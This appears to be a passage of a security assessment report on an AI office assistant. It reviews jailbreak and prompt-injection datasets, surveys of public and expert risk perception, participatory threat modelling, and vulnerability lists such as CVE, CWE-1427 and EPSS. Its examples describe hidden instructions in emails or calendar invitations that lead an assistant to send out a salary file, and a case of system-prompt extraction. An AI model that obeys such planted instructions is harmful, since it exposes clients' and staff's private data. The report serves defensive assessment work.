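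Security teams can now use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System instead of building their own predictor from tweets. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the system, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each CVE in the next 30 days. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Repeating the original study would cost much more now, because Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data feed in 2023.

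Both replacements depend on CVE numbers. The assessors can look up EchoLeak, which has one, but a new way of wording a hidden instruction normally doesn't get one. Forums and social networks are still among the few public sources on attacks of that kind.

### Collections of jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model break its rules. People began swapping jailbreaks online soon after ChatGPT appeared, and researchers began collecting them. *Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study, searched Reddit, the chat service Discord, other websites and existing datasets. It found 654 prompts in one Reddit forum, including 24 jailbreaks, and 278 prompts on one Discord server, including 67 jailbreaks.

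The study used the forums' own tags, such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass", to find candidates. In a forum devoted to jailbreaks, it treated every submission as a candidate. On Discord, the researchers searched the 20 ChatGPT servers with the most members, so they largely missed small and private groups. Tags were a sensible starting point, though they show only what the poster or forum thought the prompt was.

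For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues reused prompts from this collection, relabelling them by hand after finding the original labels inaccurate. They added prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked, and ordinary requests from another dataset. The resulting dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023.

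For the JailbreakChat part of the 3,900, Piet and colleagues drew a random sample for each day and gave prompts with more votes a greater chance of selection, so the total is not a count of attacks. The weighting imitates how a popular jailbreak spreads, but votes come from visitors to the website, and nobody knows how many of them used the prompt or how many other people copied it without voting.

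The dates are more useful than the totals. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When the researchers retrained a detector every week on its own judgements, it missed 0.3% over the whole period, which suggests that most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones. An assessor can therefore learn something from last month's forum posts, but the 2023 prompts, which also predate most office agents, are mainly of historical interest.

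Even a current collection would cover only part of the threat statement. The employee curious about pay can type a jailbreak into the office assistant. The outsider needs a prompt injection, and her email could ask for something ordinary that the model's general rules don't forbid, such as forwarding a file. The two kinds of attack can share wording, but a prompt that makes a chatbot swear may not help anyone steal a salary list.

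### Very large datasets of prompt injections

Public datasets of prompt injections are much bigger, and some contain hundreds of thousands of examples. In their March 2026 review, Krawczyk and colleagues divide these datasets into those they recommend, those to use with caution and those to avoid. They took the ratings from HiddenLayer's May 2025 blog post, *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, and did not test the datasets. The two publications therefore count as one opinion, which was ten months old when the review appeared.

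| Dataset | Examples | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifire benchmark | 5,000 | Recommended | Labels seem mostly correct |
| Prompt Injection Attack Dataset | 3,750 | Recommended | Several methods of attack, though no labels |
| Multilingual Prompt Injections | 1,000 | Recommended | Several European languages, though simple attacks and no labels |
| Deepset | 662 | Use with caution | Mostly attempts to provoke political bias |
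| HackAPrompt | 602,000 | Not recommended | No labels; one narrow goal |
| Prompt Injection Dataset | 535,000 | Not recommended | Some "harmless" examples aren't harmless |
| Mosscap | 280,000 | Not recommended | No labels; narrow goal; much repetition |

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the worldwide competition that produced the largest set. Many of its prompts try to make a model print one set phrase. This makes entries easy to score, but it also means that thousands of people worked on the same artificial goal. A detector could do very well on these prompts by learning to recognise the phrase, and the office would learn little from that result about whether its assistant would email a file to a stranger.

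Size is also misleading because people repackage old data. Another set of 535,000 prompts, not in the table, is a version of HackAPrompt with unreliable labels at the harder levels of the contest. Adding the two sets together would count many prompts twice.

HiddenLayer somewhat inconsistently criticises HackAPrompt for having no labels but recommends two smaller datasets that have none either. HackAPrompt's narrow goal and weak attacks are therefore better reasons to avoid it than the missing labels. The post ends by recommending security companies like HiddenLayer, but readers can easily check its complaints about the data by reading a few dozen examples.

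HiddenLayer did run one small check, giving samples from four datasets to three language models and measuring how often they refused to answer. The models refused HackAPrompt's inputs much less often than malicious inputs from two recommended sets, which HiddenLayer took as a sign that HackAPrompt's attacks were weak. But as HiddenLayer points out, a model also fails to refuse when an attack succeeds. Someone would have to read the models' responses to tell weak attacks from successful ones.

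### What to do with a story or a post

If one of the assessors finds a forum post claiming that an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation gets past the office assistant's filters, she can send such an invitation to a test copy of the assistant that has access to a fake salary file. She can repeat the test several times because the model's behaviour varies. She should note the date and model version and ask the provider whether it knows of the trick. She loses an afternoon if the claim is false or planted, but if it is true, she may have found the weakness before anyone used it against the company.

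A news story about a leak at another company gives a threat modeller a product name to search for and people to contact, and may show that an attack she thought was only theoretical has happened. She should look for the original statement, court filing or technical report before adding the case to the attack history, because ten articles may all repeat one press release.

Counting the posts or stories is much riskier, because an error affects every decision that uses the number. If the news contains 40 stories about attacks on one assistant and four about a competitor's, the figures don't show which product is safer, because the first may have ten times as many customers, a more famous maker or one leak that every paper covered. The assessors also can't rank methods of attack by the number of forum posts or votes, which mostly reflect what hobbyists enjoy sharing. A sudden rise in posts about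 calendar invitations is a good reason to test them this week, but the assessors can't use it to estimate how many hostile invitations will arrive this year.

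## Public attitudes and experience: surveys, consultation and participatory threat modelling

In a survey, assessors choose the people and the questions, whereas reporters and forum users decide what to write about. A survey can therefore reach the clients whose letters the office assistant reads, most of whom will never post about it. The assessors then have to work out what kind of evidence each answer provides.

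### Attitude, perceived likelihood and experience

Suppose the company sends its clients a questionnaire about the assistant. One client writes that she would hate a stranger to see her letters. This is an attitude, a feeling about a possible harm. Another expects someone to trick the assistant within a year, which is a perceived likelihood. A third writes that the assistant sent him a summary of someone else's contract in March. This is a report of an experience, and the assessors can check it against the sent folder.

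Survey questions often mix up perceived likelihood, perceived severity and personal experience. "Are you worried about AI and cybercrime?" could get a yes from someone who thinks such crimes are common, someone who thinks they are rare but terrible, or someone who lost money to one last year.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, measured attitudes and perceived likelihood separately. They showed people short scenarios about AI ten years from now and asked how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. Across 71 scenarios, the German public's average ratings of likelihood and risk had a correlation of only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. For example, people rated AI that decides about our deaths as very risky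 but unlikely, and AI that drives cars as very likely but less risky. Assessors therefore can't infer what people think is likely from what they fear.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans (students, League of Women Voters members, business club members and risk experts) to rate thirty activities and technologies. The groups rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it.

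All four groups gave similar ratings on these characteristics. They put nuclear power at or near the bad end of nearly every scale. But the League members ranked nuclear power first of the thirty for overall risk, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgements mostly followed the number of deaths per year, and the other groups also gave weight to the characteristics.

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews this research and reports that most of the characteristics fall into two clusters. Dread covers risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or involuntary, and unfamiliarity covers those that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood. People tend to judge a technology as riskier if they dread it, even if it has killed few people. An AI office assistant would probably score low on dread but high on unfamiliarity, because it is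 new, works out of sight and may leak a file months before anyone finds out.

A client who never agreed to let software read her letters has a real complaint even if the software is safe, so it would be wrong to treat these reactions as simple mistakes. A US National Academies guide to risk controversies calls the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risks misconceived, and argues that laypeople and experts are solving different problems. The assessors have to deal with both problems, but the client's lack of choice doesn't affect the number of hostile emails.

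*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), a study of US adults, notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to feel the same about others. A client's worry about the office assistant may therefore come partly from worry about other technologies, such as self-driving cars.

### The same questions put to the public and to experts

Several surveys published in 2025 and 2026 compare the views of the public and AI experts. In these surveys, the two groups disagree most about AI's benefits and agree much more about its harms.

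Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) reports separate surveys of 5,410 US adults, conducted in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and 74% expected it to make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that both groups were highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, but that the public was more worried than the experts about job loss.

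*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world, carried out in June and July 2024. It reused questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The public were also more likely to think the risks outweighed the benefits (28%, compared with 9% of researchers). But when both groups picked possible harms from a list, they had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

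The comparison is approximate because the two groups answered in different years and mostly in different countries. The researchers who replied may also differ from those who didn't. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4.3% of those invited.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, while 3% named existential risk. The paper uses the 3% to argue that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. This is weak evidence, because the question allowed only one answer and someone who named malicious use may also worry about extinction.

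The most detailed comparison is *Charting the AI perception gap*, which Brauner and colleagues published in a journal in April 2026. They surveyed 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The scores below run from −100 to +100, so a likelihood score of 68 doesn't mean that 68% of people expect the scenario.

| Scenario for the next ten years | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
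|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is humorous | 44 | −18 | −60 | −23 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| AI helps us to have better relationships | 0 | −46 | −31 | 33 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| AI knows my secrets | 53 | 18 | 42 | 46 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

The public and the experts differed most in likelihood over whether AI would be humorous, and most in risk over whether it would help people have better relationships. Neither result is much use to a security assessor. The last two rows, on criminal misuse and AI that knows people's secrets, are more relevant. Experts thought both scenarios were considerably more likely than the public did, so an assessor who adjusted her likelihood estimates towards public opinion would lower them.

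Small differences in this table may be due to chance, because each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios and so about 25 experts rated each one. Their expertise was in AI rather than in attacks, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. All of these surveys collected their answers before agents were common in offices, so even those published in 2026 describe opinions about older systems.

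### Should public worry raise a rating?

An assessor might argue that she should rate a threat higher because the public is worried about it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The people surveyed are worried about the threat that the assessor is rating.
2. People worry more about threats that are more likely or more harmful.
3. Their worry gives the assessor information that she has not already counted.
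4. If she learns that a threat is more likely or more harmful than she thought, she should raise its rating.

Surveys rarely ask about anything as specific as a hidden instruction in an email, which is a problem for the first premise. Someone who ticks "cybercrime" may be thinking of stolen bank cards. The assessor can ask narrower questions instead. This should work for staff who use the assistant every day, but it will work less well for clients who first hear of hidden instructions from the questionnaire, because the description may alarm them.

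The main objection to the claim that worry follows likelihood and harm comes from Slovic's work, which shows that people also worry more about what is new or outside their control. One reply is that people often dread features that make a harm worse, such as the victim being unable to avoid or undo it. I think this reply successfully defends the part of the claim about harm.

The third premise fails if the public's worry comes from news stories the assessor has already read, because she would count the stories twice, along with the press's preference for covering famous companies. But some people worry because of something that happened to them, and newspapers never report most of those events. She can tell these two sources of worry apart by asking people what prompted theirs.

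The last premise is hard to dispute, but "rating" combines separate scores for likelihood and impact, so evidence that a leak would hurt people badly should raise only the impact score. The distinction matters even though the overall risk goes up either way, because a higher likelihood score is a reason to look harder at who can reach the mailbox, while a higher impact score is a reason to find out which files would hurt people most.

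If the people affected explain why a harm would be bad for them, the assessor can raise its impact score, but she needs to know what has happened to them before she raises its likelihood score.

### What attitudes can tell an assessor

The company may see a leaked salary list as a week of embarrassment and a legal bill, but an employee whose entry shows four months of sick pay may feel that it tells the whole office she was ill. The assessors can't learn how severe this harm is from the assistant's design or the attack history, so they have to ask her or someone in her position.

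People outside the project may also name harms that nobody on it has considered. For example, a job applicant may worry that the assistant will summarise her application badly and that no person will read the original. One such survey answer is enough to add an entry to the list.

Attitudes can also reveal a motive for attack. The staff who stalled or sabotaged data labelling in the 2022 survey felt threatened by automation, and many people have similar fears. The German public gave AI that destroys many jobs an overall value of −34, while the experts gave it +3. But general hostility to AI is weak evidence about this office. Resentment among the company's own staff is more relevant, because they can reach the assistant. It could justify another row in the threat statement or a stronger entry under intent, but not a count of attackers, because even if 60 of the 200 staff resent the assistant,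 perhaps none would damage it.

Finally, attitudes affect how much damage an incident does after the first harm. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that risks experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large social and economic effects because hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes. If the assistant leaks one harmless letter, the company may lose more from clients who leave than from the leak itself. The assessors can ask clients what they would do, though more will probably say they would leave than actually would.

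The assessors can't tell from any of this whether the assistant would obey a hidden line in an email. That depends on the model, its instructions and its permissions, and clients' worries don't change any of these. Most clients have never seen the assistant work. Brauner and colleagues caution that even experts are usually only slightly better than laypeople at forecasting.

Attitudes can still affect likelihood indirectly. Hostility may lead to more attempted attacks. Staff who trust the assistant too much may approve its messages without reading them, so assessors should be concerned if staff are not worried.

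For direct evidence of how likely threats are, the questionnaire should ask about experience: "Has the assistant ever opened, changed or sent something that you did not ask it to? When, and what happened?" Respondents can't report leaks they didn't notice, but assessors can look up each reported incident in the logs.

### Participatory threat modelling

Questionnaires still depend on the assessors to think of the questions. *Participatory Threat Modelling* (Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) used a more open method, in which ordinary people described their own threats. Its eight workshops had 10–12 people each, about 90 in total. Four were in person in the UK and four were online because of Covid. The organisers recruited through flyers, social media and newsletters, and worked with groups including Extinction Rebellion Oxford and Victims of Image Crime.

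The Oxford Internet Institute's *Reconfigure* (2021), the full project report, describes a threat-modelling session, held after an introduction, in which the organisers asked participants three questions: which parts of their digital presence mattered most to protect; what made them feel threatened online and when they had last felt unsafe; and which parts of their security they would like to improve. Participants then got practical help with their own devices and accounts, and ended with a general discussion. They could type anonymous answers on their phones, which appeared on a shared screen so that others could respond.

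The researchers collected 419 typed answers, recorded four focus groups and interviewed seven people afterwards. Two researchers separately sorted each document by topic and theme, then compared their results and settled any differences.

Participants named many ordinary threats, such as stolen passwords, and several that Slupska and colleagues found missing from standard threat models. The right-hand column below adds a similar threat for the office assistant.

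| Threat from the workshops | Why a standard list may omit it | Similar threat in the office |
|---|---|---|
| A former partner posts intimate images, and strangers keep sharing the links | The former partner may not have broken into anything | An employee asks the assistant for a former partner's new address |
| An online bank shows a trans customer's legal name with each payment | The software works as its designers intended | The assistant greets someone by a name from an old file |
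| Employers look through old personal data | Security teams usually work for the employer | A manager asks for everything an employee has written about her health |
| A person giving technical help sees private files | Helpers need access to do their job | An administrator reads private letters in the assistant's logs |

In most of these cases, the person who causes harm uses a product in the normal way. An earlier study by one of the researchers found a similar gap in threat models for smart homes, most of which cover remote hackers and thieves but not a current or former partner. The threat statement for the office assistant has the same gap. It includes an employee curious about pay, but the assessors should also add a manager who can open everything and has a bad reason to do so.

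The workshops can't show how common any of these threats are. The Oxford Internet Institute warns that the samples are not representative, because the organisers recruited locally and through their own networks. Of those who gave their gender, 65.6% were women and 9.8% were non-binary, and most participants seemed well educated and fairly comfortable with technology. The organisers also began by describing their own backgrounds and motivations. This and the shared screen may have influenced the answers. These problems matter much less when the workshops are used to find new threats.

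It is harder to decide which concerns to leave out. Some participants felt threatened by targeted advertising, and Slupska and colleagues ask what cybersecurity would look like if it defended people against such advertising. A threat model that included everything people dislike about a product would be too long to use. For each suggestion, the assessors should be able to say who or what could cause the harm, how it would happen and who would suffer. If they can't, they should record the suggestion as a complaint about the product.

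Researchers have continued this kind of work under the name human-centred threat modelling, which studies how people define and deal with threats in their own social and technical circumstances. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers about how they do it, and describe the area as still emerging. Applications to AI systems are hard to find, and no series of workshops on office agents seems to have been published.

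The company could run a small session in an afternoon. The assessors might ask ten people what they would least like the assistant to open or send, and when it last made them uneasy. Anonymous answers are a good idea because staff will be less frank about managers if a manager is in the room. Clients should probably have their own session.

### Information sources in the EU code of practice

The EU has put consultation on an official list of inputs for the most advanced models. In July 2025 it published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the relevant passage is Measure 3.1, "Model-independent information", in the Safety and Security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list eight ways for a company to gather information about a risk beyond tests of its own model:

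1. web searches, including open-source intelligence methods
2. literature reviews
3. market analyses, for example of what other models can do
4. reviews of training data, for example for signs of poisoning
5. reviews of past incident data and incident databases
6. forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power
7. interviews with experts, or expert panels
8. "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods"

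The last item is for studying matters such as a model's effects on people, including vulnerable groups. Signatories promise to gather relevant information "using methods such as" these eight, with a breadth and depth that suit the risk. Because the methods are examples, a company could apparently follow the measure without asking the public anything.

Companies must use whatever they gather when they list possible risks, design tests of the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The measures on these steps don't specify whether a survey of public fears should affect the estimate of probability or only the estimate of severity. Measure 3.5 adds sources for use after release, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, and monitoring of public forums and social media.

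Few companies have to consider the list. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". An office that only installs an assistant is not such a provider. The AI Act's duties apply to providers of these models whether or not they sign the code, and the code gives them one way to show that they comply. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5–15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

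The European Commission lists 28 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. If the chairs' estimate is right, many of the 28 make no model that this chapter covers.

It is hard to tell how signatories have used Measure 3.1. They must describe their risk analysis in a report to the EU's AI Office, which must respect commercial confidentiality, and there does not seem to be a public account of which of the eight methods any company chose. The assessors can ask their assistant's provider whether it has surveyed people who use similar assistants, what it asked them, and whether anyone reported a leak.

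## What counts as a weakness in an AI system and where known ones are listed

Even if nobody has reported a leak, the office assistant may have weaknesses that other people have already found in the same model, the same software or similar agents. Looking these up takes much less work than finding them again. But the people who keep the public lists disagree about what to include, mainly because they don't agree on whether a model that misbehaves has a vulnerability.

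### Four hard cases

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is usually a mistake that breaks a security rule and the maker can correct. The CVE numbering system uses a narrow definition, which NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For an AI system, an assessor can ask whether the behaviour breaks a stated policy, whether anyone can fix it, and who would have to.

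The easiest case is a coding error in software that runs models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) cites an advisory about unsafe deserialization in vLLM, a program for running language models on a server. Deserialization turns stored or transmitted data back into working objects, and if it is done unsafely, the program may run commands hidden in the data. No operator wants strangers to run commands on its server, and the maintainers can fix the code, so this is an ordinary software vulnerability.

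A model that users can talk out of its rules is harder to classify. It usually breaks a policy the provider has written down, but the provider can't fix it like a line of code. More training may make a jailbreak work less often, but a different wording may still succeed. NVIDIA argues that such a model is only applying its parameters as trained, and that the application around it should catch the hostile prompt.

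An image classifier that misreads an altered stop sign may not break any policy, because classifiers also misread some ordinary photographs and few makers promise that theirs won't. To show a violation, a tester would have to show that the error rate under stated conditions is higher than the maker promised. If the classifier is part of a car, the carmaker can also have the car check signs against a map, so the best fix may be outside the model.

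The last case is the office assistant's permission to email files to any address. All the software works as designed, and the permission breaks a policy only if the company has a rule against giving agents more access than they need. Yet this is the easiest of the four to fix, because an administrator can remove the permission in a few minutes.

| Case | Breaks a stated policy? | Can anyone fix it? | Who? |
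|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error in a model server | Yes | Yes, with an update | The software's maintainers, then each operator |
| Model that users can talk out of its rules | Yes, the provider's rules | Only partly | The provider; the application's maker can limit the damage |
| Classifier that errs on altered images | Only if the maker promised better | Only partly | The classifier's maker, or the maker of the product around it |
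| Agent with too many permissions | Only if the company has such a rule | Yes, by changing a setting | The company that uses it |

This report counts all four as weaknesses because a threat source could exploit or trigger each of them. An assessor needs this broad definition because the salary list can leak through any of the four.

NVIDIA defends the narrow one by asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is nearly always no. A notice that one model is open to jailbreaks would indeed give users little information, because other models are too. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned, because users can identify that file and replace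 it.

NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database as a command, the fault is in the website. A programmer can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, but language models have no equally reliable separation, so the maker of an agent can't fully fix prompt injection from outside the model. NVIDIA also publishes its own models, which gives it a reason to prefer a rule that keeps them off the list. However, the same rule leaves its drivers and other software on the list, and these account for many CVEs.

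### How the CVE system numbers flaws

The CVE Program gives each known flaw in a product a number and a short public record, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. MITRE maintains the system with backing from CISA. Companies can join as numbering authorities and assign numbers within an agreed scope, often their own products. "Authorities of last resort" handle flaws that no other authority covers.

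OpenAI (2025) is one of these authorities, and its policy would exclude most of the hard cases. Jailbreaks, false answers and other model behaviour are out of scope, and people should report them through a separate channel. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers, and it never assigns them to misconfigurations.

The rule about servers makes sense if a CVE number is mainly a signal to install an update, because customers have nothing to install. But it leaves the office's assessors without a public record of flaws in a product that runs entirely on the provider's computers. Companies also differ in practice, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though Copilot is a hosted service. If the assessors find no CVEs for their assistant, they should ask about the provider's numbering policy before treating this as good news.

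The CVE Program's position seems close to NVIDIA's. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group had drafted guidance on when to assign CVE numbers to flaws in AI products, with a focus on deserialization and prompt injection. The group held that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. The Board wanted precise guidance on how to tell vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

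A separate and fast-growing group of CVEs credits AI with finding the flaw. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI in vulnerability research, estimates that records crediting a system based on a language model grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026 (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8). Most of these records need not involve AI products, so an assessor who searches the CVE list for a model's name may find flaws that the model discovered in other software, such as a web browser.

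### What CWE now says about prompt injection

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also runs, lists types of weakness. A CVE number identifies one flaw in a particular product, and a CWE number identifies the kind of mistake behind it.

Prompt injection has had its own number in the CWE list, CWE-1427, since version 4.16. CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines it as a product building prompts from outside data so that the model can't tell users' input from the developer's instructions. The entry is a subtype of command injection, in which a program passes an outsider's text to something that carries out commands. It therefore places the mistake in how the prompt is built, although it also lists training that doesn't account for hostile input as a possible origin.

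The entry is narrower than its subject suggests. According to a note in it, jailbreaks and prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted may have a different root cause. The outsider's white-on-white instruction came from an untrusted third party, so searching only for CWE-1427 could miss the flaws most like the office assistant's.

Only 29 CVEs cited CWE-1427 by mid-November 2026. In one of the newest, users of OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, could make its chat assistant reveal its system prompt. Another concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an AI agent that took in hostile text through its document search function. The company that assigned the Reasonix CVE also classified the flaw as accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. Reasonix's maintainers have released a fixed version, so a prompt injection flaw in the software around a model can be fixed even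 if the model remains susceptible to injected instructions.

CWE also has entries for some of the other hard cases. PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework* describes CWE-1039, on adversarial inputs such as the altered stop sign, and CWE-1426, on failure to check a model's output. CWE added an entry on insecure model settings in September 2025. According to CWE's *News & Events* (2026), an April release gathered AI-related weaknesses into one view, and version 5.0, released in October, lets editors record AI-specific stages of development. Types of AI weakness are therefore better covered than individual flaws. CWE has a type for the altered stop sign, but few numbering authorities would give a particular classifier a CVE for misreading one.

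### Counting AI-related CVEs

Recent counts of AI-related vulnerabilities differ greatly because researchers define "AI-related" differently. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The system labelled about 1.57% as relevant to AI. About two thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and one third (0.52% of all CVEs classified) involved attacks on AI itself.

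For the security company Trend Micro's report *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched for AI-related CVEs with a keyword filter, then used a language model to check the results. They found 6,086 from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 in 2025. Their yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 give an AI-related share of 3.3%, about twice Maugeri's. Hardware may explain much of the gap, because just over half of the 6,086 concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including ordinary driver flaws. The 1,243 CVEs in language model tools and the 363 in agents are much more relevant to the office assistant, though the categories overlap.

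AI-related CVEs rose by 34.6% in 2025, compared with 17.9% for all CVEs. CVEs count flaws that someone found and reported, whether or not anyone attacked them, so the rise doesn't show that attackers are targeting AI as businesses adopt it, as Girnus and colleagues infer. They attribute an earlier jump, from 194 AI-related CVEs in 2020 to 539 in 2021, to an audit of TensorFlow, a Google machine learning library. Closer attention from researchers could also explain part of the rise in 2025, when the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added an AI category.

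In a smaller but closer study, Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "gpt" and "langchain", and found 295 matches. They reviewed the 133 affected packages by hand because an advisory's standard fields don't show whether a language model is involved. Of the 295 advisories, 226 were for packages built for language models, 34 for packages often used with them, and 35 for unrelated software.

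They found no new kind of coding weakness. Code injection was the most common type, with 24 occurrences, followed by unsafe deserialization and command injection with 22 each. People checking the code can therefore use existing tools and skills. But the finding may partly reflect what people put in advisories, because the standard label records the coding error but not how an attacker reached it, such as through a hostile prompt that led the model to produce the dangerous input.

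Many problems never get a CVE number. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, and fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number. Several discussions can concern the same flaw, and some may only be questions, so the CVE list isn't necessarily missing 300,000 vulnerabilities. But because so few discussions have a CVE number, it is worth searching the discussion pages of any open-source software that the assistant uses.

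### Which flaws attackers have used

CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue only if the flaw has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence of exploitation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model trained on past exploitation to forecast exploitation over the next 30 days.

AI products appear in both. Expel, which monitors its customers' systems for attacks, reports that CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, in March 2026. Expel also lists EPSS scores for ten AI products. The table shows the highest score for each of six of them.

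| Product | What it does | Type of flaw | EPSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Builds AI workflows | Missing login check | 100% |
| Flowise | Builds AI workflows | Lets outsiders run code | 90% |
| Ollama | Runs models on the user's own computer | Mishandled file paths | 90% |
| LiteLLM | Connects programs to many models | Database injection | 89% |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | Lets outsiders run commands | 30% |
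| OpenClaw | Personal assistant agent | Automatic connection to an outside server | 8% |

The highest scores are all for ordinary flaws in tools that companies install and run themselves. OpenClaw, which can read files and act through messaging apps, is the product most like the office assistant and has the lowest score. Expel says attackers were more active against it earlier in the year, so a score from the spring might have been quite different.

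Expel reports that 4.2% of more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs show evidence of exploitation. The share with confirmed attacks is probably lower, because Expel's evidence includes published demonstrations and EPSS scores, which are only forecasts of exploitation. The 4.2% may also come from a smaller set. Expel's table gives 33 CVEs with evidence of exploitation out of 770 for the ten products, or 4.3%. Nine of the ten products have exactly three, which is also the number Expel chose to describe for most of them.

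VulnCheck, another security company, keeps a list of exploited flaws that is longer than CISA's. According to CyberScoop, VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the AI products affected included model-building tools, gateways, agents and workflow software. Website content management systems accounted for 163 of the total, so AI products were still a minor target by this measure. The Next Web adds that the share of CVEs that attackers exploit fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%, as the number of published CVEs grew faster than the number exploited.

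CISA's catalogue and EPSS both leave out anything without a CVE number, which includes most jailbreaks, many flaws in hosted services, and overly broad permissions set by one company. The catalogue also misses attacks that nobody noticed. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw against anyone, so a score of 90% doesn't mean this office has a 90% chance of being attacked. For the office assistant, the assessors should look up all the AI software the company runs itself and immediately update any that appears in CISA's catalogue. If the assistant runs wholly on the provider's servers, they may have nothing to look up.

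### OWASP, NIST and the AI Vulnerability Database

Other lists describe kinds of weakness or attack, so they can still help when a product has no CVEs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a top ten for language model applications. Volunteer experts propose the categories and vote on them, citing real cases as examples, but the ranking isn't a count of incidents. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection is first, the supply chain (models, data and software from other parties) is third, and excessive agency is sixth. Excessive agency is OWASP's name for the fourth hard case, an agent with too much freedom or too many permissions. A separate OWASP top ten for agents also relies mainly on expert judgement.

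Shifat and colleagues provide a rough check on the ranking. Two of them independently sorted a random sample of 100 advisories into OWASP's categories, allowing more than one category per advisory. Supply chain problems appeared in 44%, excessive agency in 20% and prompt injection in 18%. The experts may still have been right to put prompt injection first, because advisories mostly record errors in code and so probably miss many cases of it. But an assessor shouldn't use the OWASP order to estimate how common each weakness is.

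NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025, is based mostly on the research literature. It separates predictive systems from generative ones and classifies attacks by the stage of development they target and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It is the best of these sources for precise terms, but it includes attacks that nobody has used outside research. Maugeri matched CVEs to the taxonomy and found few in some categories. Those attacks may be rare, or the authorities that assign CVE numbers may exclude the flaws those attacks exploit.

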